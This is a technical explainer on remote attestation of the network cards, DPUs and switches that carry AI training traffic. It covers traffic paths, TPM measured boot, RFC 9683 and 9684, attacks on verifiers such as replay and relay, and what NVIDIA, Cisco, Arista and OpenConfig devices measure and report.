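# Attesting the switches, DPUs and network cards that carry AI training traffic

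## Which network devices carry training traffic, and what would it mean to attest them?

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs). No single accelerator has enough memory or speed for the job, so they split the work and exchange intermediate results over a network throughout the run. These results include activations, the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next, and gradients, which training uses to correct the model's weights. The weights also cross the network, for instance when the cluster saves a copy of the model. All of this traffic passes through network cards (NICs), switches and data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating system. Each of these devices runs firmware, the software built into hardware, and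 anyone who replaces it can change what the device does with the traffic.

Attestation is a device's signed report of its identity and software state, which another party checks. For a network device, the checker should be able to tell whether the device is the one the manufacturer built and whether it started the software its owner approved. The checker may be the cluster's operator, a company that rents part of the cluster, or an outside inspector.

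Training sends large amounts of data over the network. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradient payload as P × s, where P is the number of parameters in the model and s is the number of bytes per value. A model with 100 billion parameters and two-byte gradients has a payload of 200 gigabytes. If p machines each train their own copy of the model, they must combine their gradients at every update, in an operation called AllReduce. Each machine sends on average 2(p − 1)/p times the payload, which for 1,000 copies is almost 400 gigabytes per copy per update. Real runs also split each copy across many GPUs, which spreads the load over many network cards.

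### The networks inside a training cluster

Meta (2024) splits its training clusters' traffic between two networks. The front-end network connects the racks to storage. It brings in training data and carries out logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The back-end network carries only training traffic and connects the network cards (NICs) of all the GPU servers, so that any GPU can send data to any other. It uses RDMA, which transfers data directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. Some clusters run RDMA over InfiniBand, a dedicated network technology with its own cards and switches. For most of its AI capacity, Meta instead runs RDMA over Ethernet, using a protocol called RoCE.

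A rack often contains an accelerator interconnect as well. NVIDIA's is NVLink, a proprietary link with its own switches that connects GPUs at much higher speed than the back-end network.

A single rack contains many network devices to attest. In NVIDIA's reference design, *Data Center Architecture*, a GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Each tray has four ConnectX-7 NICs on the back-end network and two BlueField-3 DPUs on the front-end network, and the rack also has nine NVLink switch trays. That makes 117 network devices per rack, not counting Ethernet or InfiniBand switches. A standard block of 1,152 GPUs takes sixteen such racks.

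The same design has a separate management network that administrators use to configure everything else. It carries no gradients, but it reaches the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers that manage a server, switch or DPU independently of its main processor.

Each checkpoint contains the whole model and is sent out over the front-end network, so an operator who attested only the back-end switches would leave a route to the weights unexamined.

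### One gradient exchange, from GPU to GPU

When a GPU in one of Meta's production clusters has to send some of its gradients to a GPU in another rack, the receiver first sends a small clear-to-send packet with the size and memory location of a free buffer. The sending GPU copies the gradients into a buffer in its own memory, and once the packet has arrived, a program on the sending server's CPU instructs the NIC to write the data into the receiver's buffer.

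With a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, the NIC reads the gradients straight from GPU memory without copying them through the server's main memory, as Avesani and colleagues explain. The NIC then cuts the data into packets. On a network that uses RoCE v2, the current version of the protocol, it wraps each packet in UDP and IP headers, as used in ordinary internet traffic. The card's firmware runs all this and has several parts. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if the file changes. For the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (CoRIM is a file format for expected measurements) lists one hash for the security controller's firmware, another for the main NIC firmware, and more for the configurations that NVIDIA and the equipment maker set.

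The packets next reach a leaf switch, which connects the servers in a rack. Its forwarding chip chooses an uplink by hashing the addresses, port numbers, protocol and, in Meta's network, RDMA connection number in each packet's headers. The chip may run its own firmware, but it gets its forwarding tables from the network operating system, which usually runs on a small general-purpose processor inside the switch. Training packets normally don't pass through that processor, but an attacker who controls it can control their route through the forwarding tables.

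A switch's operating system and its chip often come from different companies. Meta runs its own operating system, FBOSS, on some switches with Broadcom chips and others with Cisco chips (Meta, 2025). Cisco offers its operating system, NX-OS, on switches for front-end, back-end, storage and management networks. NVIDIA's NVLink switch trays run a Linux-based operating system called NVOS.

From the leaf switch, packets go to a spine switch, which connects the racks, and then to the leaf switch of the receiving rack. Each switch runs the same kinds of software. Meta also built a layer above its spine switches for jobs too large for one group of racks, and a packet that crosses this layer passes through five switches. In the design that NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes for its B300 systems, packets between any two servers in the same group of 72 pass through only one switch, provided the traffic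 stays on matching ports.

The receiving NIC writes the gradients into the buffer specified in the clear-to-send packet. The receiving GPU copies them into its working memory, and the receiver announces the next free buffer.

Training software often combines gradients within each server or rack before sending anything further. On NVIDIA racks, this local exchange runs over NVLink. An NVLink switch tray has its own software stack. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the BMC image, the configuration of a programmable logic chip (FPGA), the boot firmware of the tray's processor (UEFI), the NVLink switch chips' firmware and the NVOS bootloaders.

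NVIDIA's reference design puts BlueField-3 DPUs on the front-end network, so gradients need not pass through a DPU. But a programmable NIC on the back end raises much the same questions as a DPU. Meta (2026) tested MetaRoCE, a new RDMA protocol for training networks, on programmable AMD NICs in a 64-node cluster. A BlueField card contains a NIC, a set of Arm processors and a BMC. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, one root of trust stores measurements of the Arm and NIC parts, and a separate one covers the BMC.

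### What a compromised device could do

The table assumes the traffic is unencrypted. Its entries follow from where each device sits and what it handles, not from known attacks on training clusters.

| Device | Software in control | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could alter, drop or redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end NIC | NIC firmware, security-controller firmware, configuration | All back-end traffic through that card, and possibly other memory that the server exposes to it | Gradients before they leave or after they arrive; the route, where the NIC chooses it; the memory location of a write |
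| Front-end DPU | NIC firmware, DPU operating system, DPU BMC | Training data and checkpoints | Data on its way in, checkpoints on their way out; copies to another destination |
| Leaf switch | Switch-chip firmware, network operating system | Everything that passes between its servers and the rest of the cluster | Any packet in transit; copies to another port |
| Spine switch | Switch-chip firmware, network operating system | The share of cross-rack traffic that the routing sends through it | The same, for that share |
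| NVLink switch | Switch-chip firmware, NVOS | Gradients and activations that GPUs in the rack exchange | Data on its way between GPU memories |
| BMC | BMC firmware | Ordinarily no training packets | The device itself: the BMC may restart it, change its settings or install other firmware |

Reading training traffic on an Ethernet network takes little skill. Avesani and colleagues point out that standard packet-inspection tools can capture and analyse RoCE v2 traffic, whereas NVLink needs specialised equipment. A switch can also copy packets to a spare port without changing the originals, so the training run finishes normally and its results would not reveal the copying.

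A device that alters a RoCE packet can also recompute its checksum, which is designed to catch accidental damage. An attacker might also leave the gradients intact but change where they are written in memory. In MetaRoCE, every write packet carries its own memory destination. A device on the path that changed this field could misplace the data within whatever memory the receiver has opened to that connection. An attacker could do something similar by altering the clear-to-send packet in Meta's older scheme.

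MetaRoCE also moves work from the switches to the NIC. The NIC spreads packets over many paths and can stop using any of them at any time, while the switches only have to mark congestion and balance load. The NIC's firmware therefore determines which switches carry the data, so a compromised NIC could steer a connection towards a compromised switch.

Dropped packets mostly slow training down, because workers are synchronised and a few slow ones delay the whole job. Meta reports that MetaRoCE keeps about 86% of its throughput when the network loses 1% of packets, a loss rate that would degrade RoCE v2. This tolerance makes deliberate packet dropping less harmful, and perhaps harder to detect.

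Some switches read and change gradients by design. In *NetReduce* (2020), a research design, leaf switches add up gradients from the machines below them and send partial sums to a spine switch, which completes the total. The switches must read the gradients to add them, and they rewrite both packet payloads and headers. A wrong sum would reach every participant in the job. An operator using such a design therefore has a much stronger reason to attest the switches than one whose switches only forward packets.

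The BMC's power is indirect but broad. In NVIDIA's B300 design, the management network connects the BMCs of the servers and BlueField-3 cards, the switches and the power distribution units, and it also carries the InfiniBand fabric's management traffic. An attacker who controlled this network would not see gradients, but could attack most of the devices that carry them.

### Secure boot, measured boot and the people who check

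When an operator powers on a leaf switch to add it to a training network, the switch runs a small program in read-only memory. That program loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler et al., RFC 9334), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on attestation, uses the same three layers in an example.

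With secure boot, each program checks the next one's signature and runs it only if the signature is approved. With measured boot, each program computes a hash of the next one, records it where later code cannot rewrite it, and then runs the program whatever the hash is. If someone installs an old release with a known security hole, secure boot may well accept it because the manufacturer signed it. Measured boot also runs it, but leaves a record that someone can compare with the current release's hash.

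Nothing measures the program in read-only memory. It is part of the root of trust, the hardware or fixed code that every later check assumes works correctly. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) states that an unreliable first measurement puts the validity of the entire chain in question.

The root of trust is one part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The TCB depends on the claim. If the claim is "this switch started the approved kernel", the TCB includes the read-only program, the bootloader and whatever signs the report. If the claim is "nobody on the path read our gradients" and the network is unencrypted, the TCB includes every NIC and every switch between the two GPUs.

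In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the switch is the attester and its signed measurements are evidence. A management server might act as the verifier, which appraises the evidence and issues a result. The operator's scheduling software could be the relying party, which acts on that result, in this case by sending training jobs across the switch or keeping them off it.

The verifier needs endorsements and reference values from outside. Endorsements are a manufacturer's signed statements about the device, such as its identity certificate. Reference values are the measurements that genuine, approved firmware should produce. Fedorkow and colleagues expect the manufacturer to supply both in most cases, though they leave the choice to whoever owns the verifier. NVIDIA supplies both for its networking products, as described in its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.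 An owner who accepts this relies on one company for the hardware, proof of its identity and the definition of good firmware.

One switch can also contain several attesters. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large router in which each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot passes all of it to the verifier. In NVIDIA's NVLink switch tray, the BMC similarly collects reports from separate security chips that protect the BMC image, the FPGA, the boot firmware and the switch chips. Only the security chips hold the signing keys, so a compromised BMC could withhold a report but could not forge one.

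Three technologies do most of this work on network devices.

- A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that accumulates the hashes from a measured boot in registers called PCRs. On request it signs the contents of those registers, in a report called a quote, with a key that never leaves the chip.
- DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a scheme that derives a device's keys from a hardware secret and the hashes of the code it boots, so that different code yields different keys. In the BlueField-3, NVIDIA records a hash of the first replaceable firmware (together with the hardware configuration) and another of the runtime firmware.
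- SPDM (Security Protocols and Data Models) is a protocol by which one component, often a server's BMC, asks another for its certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA supports it in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 NICs, the BlueField-3 and the switch chip of the sixth NVLink generation.

### Five checks on an attestation report

An attestation report with a valid signature may still be of little use to its recipient. How useful it is depends on five checks.

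1. Hardware holds the signing key, and the key's certificate chains to a known authority. If ordinary software could read the key, an attacker could copy it and have a clean machine answer for a bad one. Fedorkow and colleagues require the TPM to protect the keys for identity and for attestation, and they want the manufacturer's certificate to include the serial number, because evidence about software means little unless it belongs to an identified device.

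2. The report is fresh. Otherwise a device could replay the one it produced before somebody changed its firmware. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the requester chooses and the device signs along with its measurements. On NVIDIA's switch trays the requester may supply a 256-bit nonce through the operating system's interface. If the requester leaves it out, the BMC generates one, and a distant party who later receives that report cannot tell from the nonce when the device made it.

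3. The report covers the code that handles traffic. A correct hash of a switch's boot firmware leaves open which program fills the forwarding tables and what firmware the switching chip runs. Fedorkow and colleagues set the goal of measuring every piece of code that runs while the device starts, plus the settings that affect its security. They leave continuous checks on running programs out of scope, so even complete coverage describes the device mainly as it was when it started.

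4. Expected values are available. The ConnectX-8 reports its NIC firmware as a 64-byte hash, which tells a verifier nothing until somebody trustworthy publishes the value for the approved release. A verifier without reference values can notice that a device has changed since last week. It cannot tell whether last week's firmware was any good.

5. The relying party can obtain the report. NVIDIA's switch trays give out measurements only to callers who log in, over management ports. *Network Fabrics* sees no case in which an ordinary user needs direct access to the management network, and as a security rule that is sound. It does mean that a customer or an inspector depends on the operator to fetch the report. If they choose the nonce themselves, the operator can pass the report on without weakening it, since any change on the way would break the signature. The operator can also simply decline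 to ask the device.

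## How does a router or switch prove what it booted?

A router or switch with a TPM can prove what it booted by signing the hashes it recorded during startup. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a procedure for this, called Remote Integrity Verification, in RFC 9683. It combines existing specifications for TPMs, device certificates and network management. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the RFC in December 2024 as an Informational document, which offers guidance but is not a standard.

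The manufacturer, or another authority that the owner accepts, signs the reference values for a software release and makes them available to the verifier, usually a network management station. The verifier then asks the router or switch for its identity and measurements, and the device replies. Most of the procedure exists to deal with what Fedorkow and colleagues call the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software on a device can change what the device does and also stop it from reporting the change.

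### Two keys in one TPM

Before shipping the device, the manufacturer has its TPM generate an identity key pair. The TPM keeps the private key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that links the public key to the device's serial number. When the verifier opens an encrypted connection to a switch, the switch uses the private key to prove that the connection ends at the device with that serial number.

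The TPM also holds an attestation key that can sign only quotes. A valid signature from this key therefore means that the measurements came from the TPM's own registers. The identity key would be unsafe for this job because it has to sign whatever random value the other end of a connection sends. Malicious software could write a fake quote with good measurements and get the identity key to sign it as ordinary data.

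Because a switch uses separate keys for identity and attestation, a compromised switch could prove its own identity and then hand over a quote from a healthy switch. Both signatures would be valid, so the verifier has to know that both keys are in the same TPM. To establish this, RFC 9683 requires the attestation certificate to carry the same serial number as the identity certificate, and the same manufacturer to sign both.

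Owners who don't want to rely on the manufacturer's keys can install two local keys, which they need to bind together in the same way. They can certify the local keys with the manufacturer's attestation key, or inspect the device and program it in a secure location. They have to do either before the switch goes into service, so they lose some of the convenience of a device that can identify itself as soon as it's plugged in.

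### Measuring each stage

During boot, each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to one of the TPM's registers (PCRs) before running it. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which works like this:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, digest is the hash of the code about to run, and || joins two values end to end. The new register value depends on every digest so far and on their order.

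The device also records the digest and some information about the component in an event log. The log is unsigned, so a verifier checks it by repeating the extend calculation on its entries and comparing the result with the signed register values.

All this fails if software can reset the registers without properly restarting the device. An attacker could then boot a malicious kernel, reset the registers and extend them with the digests of a clean boot. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that nothing can reset the registers without rerunning the root of trust's code.

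A TPM has between 8 and 24 PCRs. Using several lets the owner update one kind of software without changing the values for the rest. The manufacturer chooses what goes where, but RFC 9683 suggests an allocation based on the one for PCs:

| What the device measures | PCR for code | PCR for configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware and its drivers | 0 | 1 |
| Drivers and startup code for add-in devices | 2 | 3 |
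| Operating system loader | 4 | 5 |
| Manufacturer-specific items | 6 | 6 |
| Secure boot policy, including the keys that approve the loader | none | 7 |
| Items that the loader measures, such as parts of the operating system | 8 | 9 |
| Items that the operating system measures | 10 | 10 |

The table has no row for the firmware of a switch's forwarding chip. A manufacturer can still measure that firmware, but an operator can't assume that a quote covers it just because the device follows the suggested allocation.

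### A one-byte change to the kernel

Suppose a switch measures its boot loader and then its kernel into the same register, which starts at zero. Real SHA-256 digests have 64 hexadecimal digits, so to keep the arithmetic easy to check, this example uses a toy hash, useless for security, in which H(a || b) is the last three digits of 31a + 17b + 7.

On a clean switch, the boot firmware hashes the boot loader and gets 412. It then extends the register, which gives 31 × 0 + 17 × 412 + 7 = 7,011, so the register holds 011. The boot loader then hashes the kernel and gets 835. Extending again gives 31 × 11 + 17 × 835 + 7 = 14,543, so the final value is 543. The manufacturer publishes 412 and 835 as reference values.

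Now an attacker changes one byte of the kernel, which with a good hash function gives an unrelated digest, say 206. The boot loader is still genuine, so it records 206 before it starts the altered kernel. The register ends at 31 × 11 + 17 × 206 + 7 = 3,850, which reduces to 850.

| Stage | Reference value | Register on a clean switch | Digest in the altered switch's log | Register on the altered switch |
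|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 412 | 011 | 412 | 011 |
| Kernel | 835 | 543 | 206 | 850 |

The verifier receives a quote for 850 and a log with the entries 412 and 206. It repeats the calculation from the log, gets 850, and concludes that the log is accurate. It compares the entries with the reference values. The boot loader matches but the kernel doesn't, so this isn't the approved kernel. The comparison doesn't show which byte changed or whether the change does any harm.

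By this point the altered kernel is running the switch, so it could edit the log and replace 206 with 835. The verifier would then calculate 543 from the log while the quote still gave 850, and would reject the switch, but it could no longer tell from the log which stage had changed. To change the register from 850 back to 543, the kernel would have to find a digest that produces 543, which is easy with the toy hash but infeasible with SHA-256.

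An altered boot loader would be worse. The firmware would record the wrong digest for the loader, but the attacker's code would then take the later measurements and could record 835 for any kernel. So once a verifier finds a bad entry, it can't rely on the later ones.

The order of events matters too, since the same two clean digests in reverse order would leave the register at 273. Early boot stages run one at a time in a fixed order, so they produce one correct final value, and a verifier that sees it can skip the log. After the operating system starts, many programs run in parallel and their order varies from boot to boot, so a register that records them may have no single correct value. The verifier then needs a log of every entry that went into the register, and it has to check that log before judging each entry. For this reason, Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers keep rare,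 important events apart from routine ones.

### The challenge and the verifier's checks

To start a check, the verifier sends the device a nonce and a list of the registers it wants. The TPM puts the register values and the nonce into a quote and signs it inside the chip. The device's operating system then sends the verifier the quote and the log.

Under RFC 9683, the verifier should not trust the device in any of these cases:

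1. The signature on the quote is wrong.
2. The nonce differs from the one that the verifier sent.
3. The log does not reproduce the signed register values.
4. Log entries that the verifier considers important do not match known good values.
5. The log as a whole breaks the verifier's appraisal policy.
6. The reply took longer than the policy allows.

The appraisal policy covers cases that hashes alone can't settle. For example, if a log shows that a switch booted from a removable drive, one administrator may treat this as a break-in and another as an authorised repair. RFC 9683 requires a policy but doesn't define its format or how the verifier passes the result to the relying party. An operator who wants to keep training jobs off a switch that fails appraisal will have to build a way to pass on the result.

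Even a quote with a fresh nonce mostly describes the device as it was at its last restart.

### Replay, relay and stolen TPMs

Fedorkow and colleagues describe several ways to cheat a verifier. Most have a technical defence, but stopping some of them depends on how well people look after the hardware and the reference values.

| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Replay: a switch returns an old quote from before it was compromised | A new nonce in every request |
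| Impersonation: the verifier connects to the wrong device | The identity key, which ties the connection to a serial number |
| Fabrication: malicious software writes its own quote | A separate attestation key, which signs only quotes made inside the TPM |
| Relay: a compromised switch returns another switch's quote | Identity and attestation certificates with the same serial number and signer |
| Theft: someone moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device | Physical protection of the switch |
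| Collision: an attacker builds malicious code with the same hash as the genuine code | TPM 2.0 with SHA-256, since TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, which has known collisions |
| Tampering with reference values before anyone signs them | Scrutiny of the supplier's build process and supply chain |

The nonce does not prevent a relay attack. Suppose an attacker controls switch A, and switch B is the same model. The verifier sends a nonce to A. A poses as a verifier and forwards the nonce to B, whose TPM returns a genuine, fresh quote from a clean boot. A then sends that quote to the verifier as its own. The signature, nonce, log and measurements are all correct.

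The verifier has to compare serial numbers to detect that the quote isn't A's. Its connection ends at A, and A's identity certificate carries A's serial number, but the attestation certificate for the key that signed the quote carries B's. If the verifier only checks that the attestation certificate comes from the right manufacturer, it will accept B's quote as proof about A.

Moving a stolen TPM into a counterfeit device defeats even that comparison, because both keys move with the chip and their serial numbers still match. The device can then extend the registers with the digests of a clean boot, whatever it runs. RFC 9683 warns that such a device may be indistinguishable from a genuine one, and says owners should protect their switches physically. That helps an operator against outsiders but does little for a customer or inspector who suspects the operator.

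### How the request and reply travel

RFC 9683 relies on a companion document, RFC 9684, for the messages themselves. That document, *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024), defines a common interface for requesting quotes and logs. YANG is a language for describing the data and operations that a network device offers to management software, which reaches them over the NETCONF and RESTCONF protocols. Unlike RFC 9683, RFC 9684 is on the IETF's standards track, as a Proposed Standard.

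The interface has one operation for quotes from TPM 1.2 chips, another for TPM 2.0, and a third for retrieving logs. A TPM 2.0 request contains a nonce, the platform configuration registers (PCRs) to report and the hash algorithm. It can also name a certificate to specify which attestation key the device should use. In the RFC's example, the verifier requests PCRs 0 to 7, hashed with SHA-256. The reply contains the certificate's name, the quote and its signature, and may include the device's uptime. The quote stays in the TPM's own format because converting it would invalidate the signature.

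The TPM signs one combined digest of all the registers in the request. If that digest changes between two checks, the verifier can't tell from it which register changed, so the device may also send the individual register values, unsigned. The verifier can hash these together and compare the result with the signed digest, so it doesn't have to work through the whole log when only one register has changed. If the unsigned values conflict with a signed result that the verifier has confirmed from the logs, the signed result takes precedence.

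RFC 9684 makes the nonce mandatory and requires that its randomness come from outside the device.

The log operation supports three kinds of log: one for boot firmware events, one for files that Linux measures before running them, and one that combines both in a single sequence for network equipment. A verifier can request only the entries after the last one it received. This limits the load on the switch, because a request for a very large log could use enough resources to disrupt service.

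An attacker could use logs and quotes to learn exactly which software versions a device runs, then look those versions up in lists of known vulnerabilities. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that devices refuse requests for logs and quotes by default and answer only authorised verifiers. This also makes relay attacks harder, because switch A in the example above would need permission to request a quote from switch B.

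### Chassis with several TPMs

Large routers and some switches consist of a chassis with removable cards. Control cards run the network operating system, while line cards hold the ports and forward packets. If a line card has its own processor and TPM, a quote from the control card doesn't cover what the line card booted.

RFC 9684 lets such a device list all its TPMs, their certificates and the card that each one measures. The entry for a card can include its board serial number and slot. The verifier can request a quote from a particular card by naming its certificate. If the verifier doesn't name one, every TPM of the relevant version replies. The list also shows whether each TPM is a hardware chip or software, which matters because software TPMs don't protect their keys the way hardware chips do.

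However, the list is ordinary management data that no TPM signs. Birkholz and colleagues leave out of scope how to communicate which TPM measured which component. A compromised control card could presumably omit a line card from the list or report the wrong slot for it. It couldn't forge that line card's quote, but a verifier that checks only the listed cards wouldn't detect that one was missing. Operators of chassis systems need their own inventory of board serial numbers to check the list against.

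### Assumptions and exclusions

RFC 9683 assumes that the manufacturer ships each device with both keys and their certificates, and the software supplier publishes signed reference values. It also assumes that the device needs no privacy. A certificate with a serial number would let others track a laptop's owner, but a switch's operator wants to know exactly which switch is answering.

The document leaves out several things, some of which matter for AI clusters. It doesn't cover devices whose owners combine hardware and software from different vendors, and Meta's FBOSS switches come close to this. The firmware's supplier may have no reference values for the operating system on such a device, and the owner has to put together a complete set. Fedorkow and colleagues point to the general attestation architecture in RFC 9334 for these devices.

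Virtual machines and containers are also out of scope, although network equipment increasingly uses them. The document leaves manufacturers to protect the code that makes the first measurement. It mentions code that nobody can change, signed updates and hardware checks as possible methods, but the TPM can't confirm that any of them worked.

### What router vendors document

Cisco had its own interface for remote attestation years before the IETF finished RFC 9684. YumaWorks' *Cisco-IOS-XR-remote-attestation-act* (2020) catalogues a YANG module for IOS XR, the operating system on many of Cisco's larger routers. The module defines data structures for boot event logs, Linux file measurements, PCR values, certificates and digests of unique hardware identifiers. These overlap heavily with RFC 9684, but a verifier written for one interface won't automatically work with the other. Cisco's command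 reference for the 8000 series routers also has a chapter on "Trustworthy Systems Commands".

Arista documents an interface that uses gRPC, a general system for calls between programs, instead of the YANG operations in RFC 9684. A notice on its website (Mahabaleshwar, 2026) describes two services: enrollz, which verifies a switch's TPM identity and installs the owner's certificates, and attestz, which checks the switch's PCRs. Both come from OpenConfig, a project that develops common management interfaces for network equipment.

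OpenConfig's *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* (2023) gives the owner more control. The owner checks the manufacturer's two certificates, then issues its own certificates for the same two keys. It can then revoke or renew these certificates itself, and it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's certificate authority at each check. It still has to trust that the manufacturer set up the keys properly.

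OpenConfig also doesn't use the log. The manufacturer calculates the final PCR values for each model and software version in advance, and the owner stores them in a database. At each check, the owner verifies the certificate, the serial numbers and the signature on the quote, then compares the reported PCR values with the stored ones. This is simpler and faster than replaying logs from many vendors in different formats. But in the earlier example, the owner would see 850 instead of 543 and wouldn't learn whether the boot loader or the kernel had changed. If the manufacturer put them in separate registers, as RFC 9683 suggests, most of that disadvantage would disappear.

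Comparing a register with a stored value works only if the register holds the same value on every switch of a model and after every restart. OpenConfig therefore advises owners to attest the boot loader, operating system image and secure boot policy, and to leave device-specific settings to the software that reads them. Fedorkow and colleagues give configuration a larger role, listing it with code and credentials as one of three kinds of thing to measure. Under OpenConfig's approach, a switch with approved software and a malicious configuration could well pass attestation.

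On a chassis with two control cards, the active card also answers requests for the standby card. The owner can't open an authenticated connection to the standby card, so the active card has to authenticate it. The standby card's TPM still signs its own quote, and the owner checks that the serial numbers in the standby card's two certificates match. But the owner has to rely on the active card to confirm that the standby card is in that chassis. This provides weaker assurance than RFC 9683, where the verifier connects directly to the device it is checking.

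OpenConfig goes further than the RFCs by requiring a new switch to pass its first attestation before it receives production credentials. The interface is still developing. Bazel Central Registry's *openconfig_attestz* (2026) lists seven releases between October 2025 and October 2026, the latest numbered 0.6.18.

Secure boot is easy to mistake for attestation in vendors' documentation. It protects the switch by checking signatures on software before running it, but it doesn't give a remote party a signed record of what the switch started. Arista's boot loader, Aboot, won't start an operating system image without a valid Arista signature (Covolato and Mahabaleshwar, 2026). Nokia's *SR Linux software overview* describes a similar chain of signature checks for its network operating system, starting from the control card's firmware. Arista also documents support for attestz, which does provide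 a signed record to a remote party.

Engineers from Juniper, Huawei and HPE helped write RFC 9684, and Juniper's Guy Fedorkow edited RFC 9683. Their work shows the companies' interest in a common procedure, but not which of their products implement it. NVIDIA ships its switch trays with an attestation key already in the TPM, in the certificate format RFC 9683 calls for.

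## What do the switches in AI clusters measure and report?

An operator may want evidence about three layers of a switch's software: the firmware and bootloaders that start its management processor (the boot chain), the network operating system that runs on that processor, and the switch chip's own firmware.

Measured boot on the management processor doesn't automatically cover the switch chip, because the chip's firmware doesn't run on that processor. To include that firmware in a signed report, another component has to measure it, which could be the operating system, a separate security chip or the switch chip itself. NVIDIA documents such a component for its NVLink switches but not for its InfiniBand or Ethernet switches.

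### InfiniBand switches running NVOS

NVIDIA's NVOS operating system runs on both InfiniBand switches and NVLink switch trays. *TPM*, a page in NVIDIA's manual for the InfiniBand version, describes three registers, all using SHA-384. Shim and GRUB in the table are bootloaders that run one after the other.

| PCR | What it records | What takes the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Platform firmware (UEFI) | UEFI, at power-on |
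| 4 | Shim, GRUB and the kernel image | UEFI measures Shim, Shim measures GRUB, GRUB measures the kernel |
| 7 | Secure boot policy, including the certificates that verify the boot components | UEFI and Shim |

PCR 4 depends on which code ran, and PCR 7 depends on whose signatures the switch accepts. If someone installs an older kernel signed under the same certificate, PCR 4 changes and PCR 7 stays the same. If someone adds a new certificate and boots a kernel signed under it, both change.

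PCR 4 combines three pieces of code in one value, so a verifier needs the event log to tell which of them changed. NVOS can upload that log to a server along with the quote, according to NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*. Release 25.02.2002 added the command for generating quotes, and release 25.02.4282 let owners import their own certificate for the attestation key.

According to the manual, a quote may include registers 1 to 30, which would leave out PCR 0. This is probably a mistake in the manual, but an operator should check that the switch does quote PCR 0.

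PCR 0 also has a more basic weakness, because UEFI measures itself. An attacker who replaced the part of UEFI that takes the measurement could still record the hash of the genuine UEFI. Preventing this would require checking that part before it runs, but the secure boot that NVIDIA's *Security* describes for NVOS starts later, with the bootloader.

The three registers cover the operating system only up to its kernel, so they miss the programs that manage the switch, which start later. NVOS can record these programs in PCR 10 using a Linux feature called IMA, but NVIDIA leaves IMA off by default.

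The manual doesn't list the switch chip's firmware among the contents of any register. The closest item is an IMA measurement of firmware files before the system loads them onto network cards. The manual's attestation chapter, NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), was last updated in June 2026 and has only one section, on the TPM. The NVLink manual's chapter of the same name, NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), has sections on SPDM and the TPM.

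NVIDIA's list of devices that support SPDM attestation does not include Quantum, its line of InfiniBand switch chips, or Spectrum, its Ethernet line, in either version 5.0 or 6.0 of its attestation document. Version 5.0 lists the NVLink 6 switch chip, three generations of ConnectX card and the BlueField-3. The version 6.0 list, in NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, adds only external roots of trust.

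On this evidence, an operator should assume that a quote from an InfiniBand switch doesn't cover the chip's firmware. If someone installs an old, validly signed release of that firmware with a known security hole, the switch still passes attestation, because UEFI, the bootloaders, the kernel and the certificates stay the same and PCRs 0, 4 and 7 keep their correct values.

### The GB200 NVLink switch tray

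The GB200 tray has extra hardware to measure its components. An external root of trust (eRoT) is a separate chip that checks and measures another component's firmware. NVIDIA lists five kinds of attesting entity on the tray, four of them eRoTs:

| Attesting entity | What it signs a measurement of | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| BMC eRoT | The BMC's software image | Management controller |
| FPGA eRoT | The configuration of the programmable logic chip | Board hardware |
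| CPU UEFI eRoT | The UEFI firmware of the tray's processor | Boot chain |
| NVSwitch eRoT | The firmware image of the NVLink switch chip | Switch chip |
| CPU TPM | The NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings | Boot chain and start of the operating system |

The eRoTs respond to SPDM requests, which travel over MCTP, a protocol for messages between components inside a machine. The TPM produces ordinary quotes. All five kinds of entity hash with SHA-384 and sign with ECDSA P-384.

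The sample output in NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* shows that a complete set of evidence from one tray contains six signed reports, because the tray has two NVSwitch eRoTs. NVIDIA expects both switch chips to run the same firmware except briefly during an update, according to its *SPDM Reference Measurements*. If their firmware measurements differ at any other time, the operator has reason to investigate, even without knowing which value is correct.

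Each component with an eRoT has two flash memories for its firmware, and the eRoT attests the contents of both. If an attacker put altered firmware in the spare memory to use after a later restart, the report would change. The eRoT also measures its own firmware, so a verifier can spot an outdated version, but the verifier has to trust the eRoT's hardware to report that measurement correctly.

The evidence includes two measurements of the tray's UEFI firmware, one from the CPU UEFI eRoT and one in the TPM's PCR 0. This largely addresses the weakness of PCR 0 on the InfiniBand switch. If altered firmware recorded a false hash of itself in the TPM, the eRoT's separate measurement would still show the change.

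There is less evidence about the operating system. Version 4.0 of NVIDIA's attestation document (NVIDIA, 2025) lists PCRs 0 to 7 for the tray, including registers for drivers, boot settings and the disk's partition table. It describes PCR 4 as holding "Shim, Grub and kernel boot loaders", which may or may not include the kernel itself. The InfiniBand manual explicitly lists the kernel image, and since both products run NVOS, the tray probably measures it too. In version 4.0, NVIDIA supplies reference values only for PCRs 0 and 7, so an owner who wants to check PCR 4 has to work out the correct value independently.

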